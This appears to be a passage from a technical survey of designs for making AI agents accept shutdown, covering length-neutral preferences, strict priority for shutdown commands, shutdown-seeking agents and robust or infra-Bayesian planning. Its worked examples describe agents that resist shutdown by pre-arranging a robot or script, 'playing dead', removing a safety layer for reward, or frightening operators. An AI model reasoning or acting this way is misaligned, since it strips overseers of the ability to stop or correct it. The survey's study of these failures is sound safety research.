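Thornley adapts an example from Soares and colleagues. An agent earns $2 over two days, and a coin toss then determines what happens on the third day. If the coin lands heads, the agent runs for a third day but earns nothing. If it lands tails, the agent could earn another $3, but there is an 80% chance that its operators will shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will cut this chance to 20%.

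Short runs are worth $2 with or without the robot. Long runs are worth an average of $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because more of them are profitable when the robot is there. The agent therefore builds the robot, which resists shutdown on the agent's behalf. If the agent gives both lengths equal weight, it will pay up to about 42 cents for the robot.

Once the coin has landed, the agent has no reason to use resources on resistance, so the problem arises only if it can arrange the resistance in advance. Thornley expects such arrangements to take enough resources to deter the agent, or at least to be easy to notice, because the agent gains nothing by using more resources to hide them. But for a software agent, the robot might be a scheduled script that takes seconds to write, which may not be enough work to deter it.

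Resisting shutdown can also look better to an agent that is neutral about how long it runs if it takes surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its own power. It might expect to make ten paperclips later if it resists and survives, but only two if it complies and operators happen to leave it on. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a token attempt. In his example, the token attempt raises its chance of surviving from 10% to 10.01%.

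### Whether the property lasts

An agent might want to close the gaps in its preferences because others can exploit them, as they can exploit the circular preferences in Omohundro's example. Suppose an agent expects a long run with ten repairs. It has no preference between that and a short run with five repairs, so it may accept a swap. It also has no preference between the short run and a long run with nine repairs, so it may swap again. It has now lost a repair, though neither swap gave it something it liked less than what it had.

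Thornley's answer is resolute choice, in which the agent makes a plan and sticks to it. A resolute agent that started with ten repairs would refuse any series of swaps that ended with nine. Some philosophers consider this irrational because the agent's choice then depends on its past, but designers only need agents that can choose this way. They would also have to train the agent to be resolute, though, and not just neutral.

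The agent in the coin example is inconsistent in another way. Before the toss, it wants someone to resist shutdown if the coin lands tails, but afterwards it won't give anything up to resist. It might therefore want to change its own preferences in advance. Thornley expects this to be difficult and take a lot of resources, and says that operators can make it harder and more resource-intensive.

Further training is probably a greater danger to Neutrality than self-modification. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced Neutrality in all four language models, from 0.23 to 0.03 in Qwen3-14B. These models hadn't gone through DReST first, so this doesn't directly test whether the property lasts, but it does show that ordinary rewards tend to reduce Neutrality when longer runs score higher. The update recommends that companies use DReST in the environments where they would train their agents anyway, with options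 such as requesting more time or spending resources to keep running. The training that makes an agent more capable would then also keep it neutral, though later fine-tuning on long tasks with an ordinary reward might undo this.

### Strict priority for shutdown commands

Benavoli and colleagues let the agent's preference about shutdown depend on the command. The agent prefers to be off if the operator says "shut down" and to stay on if the operator says "don't shut down". They show that this isn't enough if the agent adds the value of obeying to the value of its task, for the same reason that a fixed penalty failed on large jobs. They therefore use a lexical ranking, in which the agent compares acts first by whether they respect the shutdown command and considers the task only to break ties.

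An agent that gives strict priority to obeying shutdown commands could, unlike a length-neutral agent, prefer a longer run whenever nobody had told it to stop. But uncertainty makes strict priority harder to apply. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of missing a shutdown command, and can reduce that chance slightly by checking its messages again. If it ranks acts by their chance of disobedience, no amount of work can outweigh even this tiny reduction, so it will keep checking and make no repairs. Designers could tell it to ignore differences below some threshold, but they would have to choose the threshold, and many small risks can add up to a large one.

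An agent that only had to obey commands could avoid disobeying by preventing commands from reaching it. Nayebi's design therefore also ranks keeping the off switch accessible as a separate priority.

Benavoli and colleagues also say that the rule, though simple, is hard to train into a model using examples of people's preferences. They cite tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers usually intend the system prompt to take precedence, so those models hadn't reliably learned even an ordinary order of priority.

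### Agents that want to be shut down

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson defend a different design, in which the agent wants to be shut down. Thornley's first theorem implies that such an agent will choose Cause. It has no reason to resist when its operators want to shut it down, but they may have trouble getting it to do any work, as with Martin and colleagues' agent with negative rewards.

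Operators could get work from such an agent by offering to switch it off as a reward. Suppose being off is worth 10 to the agent, each day of work lowers its utility by 0.1, and the operators promise to switch it off after ten days of repairs. Doing the job is then worth 9, and refusing is worth nothing if the operators keep it running. Once the agent has finished, it has no reason to ask for more time.

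The arrangement fails if the agent finds a quicker way to be shut down. If it could get the operators to switch it off tonight by causing an alarm, at a loss of 0.5, doing so would be worth 9.5 and the faults would go unrepaired. The operators lose only the work if the quickest way is for the agent to end its own process, but if the quickest way is to frighten them into pressing the button, the agent has a reason to do harm, which is the danger Soares and colleagues raised. An agent that wants to stay off may also try to prevent anyone from restarting it, so operators would have to make sure it cared only about being switched off, not about what happened afterwards.

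## Agents designed for an incomplete world model

An agent that is neutral about how long it runs still needs a world model to compare its options within each run length. If that model leaves out something important, the agent can misjudge its own work and misunderstand why its operators want to stop it. Researchers have proposed several ways for agents to act well with incomplete models. These methods do not necessarily make agents more willing to accept shutdown, because an agent that is cautious about the unknown can be as wary of being switched off as of continuing to run.

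### How a Bayesian agent goes wrong

A Bayesian agent gives each of its hypotheses a probability and raises the probabilities of those that predict well. The usual guarantees that it will learn to act well assume that one of its hypotheses is true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call such assumptions unrealistic for agents in the physical world, which is far more complex than the agents themselves.

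If none of an agent's hypotheses is true, their probabilities still add up to 1, so the agent can become almost certain of a false one. Suppose an agent wants to know how often a shutdown request means that its work has become dangerous. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses, 1% of requests and 20%. In fact, its operators make routine requests, which never mean danger, and emergency requests, which mean danger 90% of the time. After 50 routine requests, the agent is 99.998% sure of the 1% hypothesis.

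Suppose the agent's work is worth 9 when all is well and a disaster is worth −200. When the first emergency request arrives, the agent ignores it because it estimates that carrying on is worth about 6.9, although the true value is about −179. Additional routine requests beforehand would only have made the agent more confident, because its 99.998% measures only how the two hypotheses compare with each other, and both may be false.

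Planning makes the problem worse, because a planner looks for the acts with the highest estimated value, and those estimates are often too high. Suppose an agent has a familiar plan, correctly valued at 5, and ten unfamiliar plans, each worth 0. Its estimate for each unfamiliar plan is independently equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. The chance that it overrates at least one of them is 1 − (½)¹⁰, or 99.9%. It will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan, expecting 10 and getting 0.

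Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, proposes that any powerful agent with an imperfect model should estimate how uncertain each prediction is and reduce the utility of acts with uncertain results. If the agent subtracts 6 from the score of each unfamiliar plan, the overrated ones drop to 4 and it chooses the familiar plan. Holtman presents this as a design requirement and doesn't prove how well it works. The method depends on the agent recognising which predictions are unreliable, and the agent that ignored the emergency request would not have noticed any that needed correcting.

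The same deduction for uncertainty can make an agent resist shutdown. Suppose an agent expects to achieve a value of 5 by staying on and expects its successor to achieve 6. It can predict its own work well but not its successor's, so it subtracts 2 from the successor's value, leaving 4, and stays on.

In Holtman's design, a separate layer makes the agent accept shutdown. He simulates an agent that runs a car factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production. After that, it loses 2 for each petrol car and gets 1 for each electric car. Without the layer, the agent builds fewer cars so that it can lobby people to press the button later. The layer removes the reason to lobby by giving the agent a compensating reward, like the one Carey examined, equal to what it expects to lose because of the press.

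Holtman proves that the layer works for a perfectly informed agent in a large class of environments, and says it would also make a learning agent safer under certain conditions. But no design works in every environment. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent new petrol cars if it removes the layer, and the agent accepts an offer of six. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its own reward function raises the number of cars needed to 5,006. Too large a penalty would make the agent devote its resources to guarding against unlikely hazards such as meteorites.

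### Planning for the worst model

Instead of correcting a single model, an agent can plan for a whole set of them. In a robust Markov decision process, each act in each state has a set of possible probabilities for what happens next. The agent chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest when the least favourable probabilities in the set apply:

max over policies of [min over models of expected total reward]

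If the true model is in the set, the agent's expected reward can't fall below this value. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed this approach in 2005.

For a single choice, economists call the same rule maxmin expected utility. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), it follows from natural axioms on preferences. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) motivates it with two urns of coloured balls, one half red and the other of unknown composition. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, and no single probability for the second urn can explain this. If a win pays 100, a bet on the first urn is worth 50, while the worst case for a bet on either colour from the second urn is 0 if that urn could contain any mixture.

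Whether worst-case planning leads to shutdown depends on what the models predict will happen once the agent is off. Suppose an agent controls the pumps at a reservoir. In model A the pumps are sound, and in model B they have a hidden fault that running makes worse. Stopping them might be fairly harmless, or it might cause a flood:

| | Model A | Model B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 10 | −20 | −20 |
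| Shut down, if the pumps can safely stand idle | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Shut down, if idle pumps cause a flood | 0 | −40 | −40 |

The agent shuts down if the pumps can safely stand idle and otherwise keeps running. In the flood case, running is better under both models, so an agent that averaged over the two models would also keep running.

But worst-case planning can also make an agent resist shutdown when averaging wouldn't. Suppose a better successor usually takes over, so being off is worth 12 in model A but still −40 in model B. If model B has a probability of 5%, being off is worth 9.4 on average and running is worth 8.5, so an ordinary agent accepts shutdown. A worst-case planner refuses because its worst outcome is −40 if it is off and −20 if it keeps running.

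The rule does not weight the models by likelihood, so one far-fetched model in which the successor does great harm can make the agent resist shutdown. Designers could leave such models out, but the agent's willingness to shut down would then come from the designers' assumptions about what happens when it is off rather than from its caution.

### Pessimism with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) object that the usual robust methods need roughly accurate probabilities for every state. To learn those probabilities, an agent would have to observe the failures it is supposed to avoid. In their design, the agent can instead hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human.

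The agent selects world models from most to least probable until they cover more than a share β of its belief. With β at 0.95 and four models at 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, it selects the first three. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across the selected models.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent picks one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities. It calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. The mentor acts if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

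Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that if something has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause it. Designers don't need to describe the event, but a program must be able to recognise it within given limits on time and memory.

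The proof uses a second model that makes the same predictions as the true world model until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was at the start. If β is high enough, the second model is always among those the agent considers, and any act that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses a different act or asks the mentor.

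The required β can be very close to 1. Let *w* be the probability the agent initially assigns to the true model, and *c* the twin's probability relative to that of the true model. The chance that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β)/(*cw*). If *w* is 1% and *c* is one in a thousand, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. If a long period under the mentor's control first raises *w* to 50%, a β of 0.999995 is enough.

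Of the designs for incomplete models, we have the best reason to expect the pessimistic agent to accept shutdown. Another of Cohen and Hutter's results implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't resist shutdown if its mentor would never resist it.

However, complying with a shutdown request is also unprecedented the first time. The agent will consider models in which compliance leads to zero reward forever and models in which refusal does. If it has no safer option, it asks the mentor, so the mentor must be available and willing to shut it down. Operators could set a precedent by pausing the agent regularly, but no agent can have a precedent for its own permanent shutdown.

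A mentor who sometimes delays shutdown also sets a precedent for delay. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only ½. In the long run, their agent chooses heads more than half the time. By the same reasoning, if a mentor delayed some shutdowns to finish a job and this earned more reward, the agent might delay shutdown more often than the mentor did.

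The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter make this plausible by allowing an enormous class of models, such as every world that a program can simulate. The agent therefore handles unknown dangers by including them all in its models, which no practical system could do. Designers would have to use approximations, and the guarantees may not hold for those.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

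A hypothesis can describe only part of the world. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions over everything the agent might observe. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.) In one example, the agent sees a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it. The incomplete model includes every distribution with this property, however the other bits are generated.

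Kosoy proves that for any list of incomplete models, a forecaster exists whose predictions converge to each model on the list that the true world satisfies. The proof treats forecasts as prices in a betting market, where each model has gamblers who would profit if the prices kept violating it. The forecaster sets prices so that the gamblers as a group can't make a profit, which limits what any one of them can win. A persistent error would let some gambler win without limit, so errors must shrink toward zero.

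Standard methods can miss such partial patterns. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) cites a proof that Solomonoff induction, the idealised prediction method behind AIXI, can fail to learn even the repeated bits. Kusum avoids this by using reflective oracles, which let a predictor use its own forecasts to build further hypotheses. One hypothesis can then predict the repeated bits and copy the predictor's forecasts for the rest.

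The hypothesis can beat the predictor by at most a fixed total, which depends on the length of the hypothesis's description. If that total is 30 bits, the predictor can assign a probability of only 50% to a repeated bit no more than 30 times, because each such forecast puts it one bit further behind.

These results concern prediction. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, adds a rule for choosing acts. The agent judges each policy by the worst case that an incomplete hypothesis allows, without assigning probabilities to the possibilities within that hypothesis. In Appel and Kosoy's version for repeated decisions, a hypothesis gives each act a set of possible distributions over results. Which distribution applies can change each time and can even depend on the agent's past behaviour. A household robot, for example, could have precise probabilities for its own movements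 and only loose limits on what people might do.

If a hypothesis is true, some act guarantees at least a certain average reward however the world behaves within the limits the hypothesis sets. Appel and Kosoy prove that an agent can learn to do nearly as well as this guarantee. Its total shortfall, or regret, grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions. If the shortfall is 10 after 100 decisions, it will be about 100 after 10,000, so the average shortfall per decision drops from 0.1 to 0.01. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. The result also requires at least one of the agent's hypotheses to be true, but a hypothesis about only part of the world is much easier to get right than a complete description.

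In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a choice between two options. One gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in risky worlds the 70% option also had a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent that started with the right odds each suffered such a loss in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that started out assuming only 1% of worlds were risky suffered one in 65% of runs.

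When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did much worse than a Bayesian agent with the right odds (median regret of 39.6 versus 0.4). The experiment also didn't test agents whose hypotheses leave out the true world, because even the badly mistaken Bayesian agent considered risky worlds possible.

An incomplete hypothesis can give an agent a new reason to resist shutdown. An agent learns a lot about what happens while it is running and very little about what happens once it is off. Suppose its hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.4 if it stays on, but allows anything from 0 to 1 if it shuts down. An agent that averaged over this range with equal weights would value being off at 0.5 and accept shutdown. The infra-Bayesian agent judges each option by its worst case, so it values being off at 0 and stays on. It would accept shutdown if it had a trustworthy guarantee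 about what follows, such as that a successor would achieve a reward of at least 0.5.

### Sticking to a plan after new evidence

A worst-case planner can change its mind in odd ways as it learns. Suppose an agent has two models and will soon see a log, which is equally likely to show an error or be clean under either model. If the log shows an error, the agent has no choice to make. If it is clean, the agent can carry on or shut down:

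| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows an error | 0 | 10 |
| The log is clean and the agent carries on | 10 | 0 |
| The log is clean and the agent shuts down | 4 | 4 |

Before the agent sees the log, a plan to carry on is worth 5 under both models. A plan to shut down is worth 2 under P and 7 under Q, so the agent plans to carry on. But once it sees a clean log, carrying on is worth 0 at worst and shutting down is worth 4, so an agent that simply updates both models abandons its plan.

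The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping track of value from possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. When the log turns out clean, the agent adds the 5 that the error case contributed under Q (half of 10) to its evaluation of Q and adds nothing to P. It still compares 5 with 2, so it follows its original plan. An infra-Bayesian agent would therefore accept shutdown if it had planned to, but in this example its plan is to resist.

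### Discovering new possibilities

Agents may also come across possibilities that none of their hypotheses included. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013). When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, they shift some probability to it from the old ones, keeping the ratios among the old ones the same.

Suppose the agent with the crashing server thinks there is a 60% chance that faulty memory is the cause and a 40% chance that faulty software is. It then discovers that the power supply could also be the cause and gives this a 20% chance. The rule reduces the other two to 48% and 32%, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

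A discovery like this can change whether the agent accepts shutdown. With a correct repair still worth 10, replacing the memory is worth 6 before the discovery and 4.8 after it. If handing over to a technician is worth 5, the agent prefers to stay on before the discovery and to hand over after it. If it had instead discovered a way for the technician to fail, its preference for staying on would have grown stronger.

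An agent may also have to act to discover anything. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) is an essay that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote about altruists who can't predict the long-run effects of their actions. It reports a simulation in which agents chose between ten projects of unknown value and a safe option worth nothing. One agent started a project only if it looked worthwhile under every belief in a wide range. It never acted in 300 runs, so it never learned anything that could narrow the range. Another agent with the same beliefs picked at random among the options it couldn't rule out, and earned about as much as an ordinary Bayesian agent.

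The essay also compares exploring with abstaining by direct calculation. An agent earns 1 per step in a familiar area and can try an unfamiliar one. With probability *p* the new area is good and pays 2 per step. Otherwise the first visit causes a loss of 50 and earns nothing for that step, and the agent goes back. Over *T* steps, exploring therefore gains *T* or loses 51 compared with abstaining, so it is better if

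*p* > 51/(*T* + 51)

The threshold for *p* is 0.84 over 10 steps, 0.34 over 100 and 0.09 over 500. If the agent knows only that *p* is between 0.15 and 0.9, then over 100 steps exploring is better for some values in that range and abstaining is better for others. From about 290 steps on, exploring is better for every value in the range.

A cautious agent can therefore still value staying on to learn. If abstaining meant shutting down and leaving a successor to do only the familiar work, an agent with a long enough horizon would prefer to stay on, even if the unfamiliar work was probably harmful.

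The philosopher Anthony DiGiovanni, whose argument the essay criticises, replied that the horizon is itself unknown. If the agent might have as few as 50 steps left, the threshold could be as high as 0.51, and the agent's beliefs no longer determine the decision. He also pointed out that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that could reverse a decision.

When an agent's beliefs don't determine which option is best, it needs another way to decide. Designers could have it follow a shutdown request whenever its options are incomparable. But this rule would fail if staying on were better under every belief the agent considered, as happens over long horizons. The strict priority for shutdown commands that Benavoli and colleagues propose avoids this failure.

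### Whether shutdown survives a small change

Designers' models are incomplete too. They may test an agent in one environment and use it in another that differs in ways they didn't foresee. Gunter and colleagues proved that nearly optimal agents that shut down in one environment also do so in sufficiently similar ones, except for agents that can "play dead".

Two states count as similar if every act earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves similar. The exception arises because, under this measure, being off is almost the same as being in a state that the agent rarely leaves. Suppose the shutdown command on a new machine only puts the agent to sleep, and at every step the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of waking itself. It sleeps for 1,000 steps on average, which counts as almost the same as being off, but it never shuts down for good. Operators would therefore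 need to check that the command shuts the agent down permanently on every machine they use.

Even without such a state, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will shut down eventually. Gunter and colleagues point out that a tiny change to the environment, adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step, would bring the average time to shutdown to at most a million steps. The agent could still run for a very long time and resist its operators before it stopped. The theorem may also hold only for changes too small to matter in practice.

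For language models, if the environment has a single off state, the chance of shutdown falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

1/(1 − λ) × [1 + 1/(1 − λ)]

Here λ is roughly the chance that an agent that hasn't yet shut down will still be running one step later. At λ = 0.9 the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.001 reduces the chance of shutdown by less than 11 percentage points. At λ = 0.99 the multiplier is 10,100, and the limit for the same change is far above 100 points, so the limit guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore weakest for agents that run for a long time, which are also the ones with the most to gain by resisting shutdown.

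The size of the change depends partly on how differently the model represents situations in testing and in use. Gunter and colleagues expect this difference to grow, because more capable models will be better at telling the two apart. Developers can at least measure the difference directly, so they could tell when good behaviour in tests no longer reliably predicted behaviour in use.
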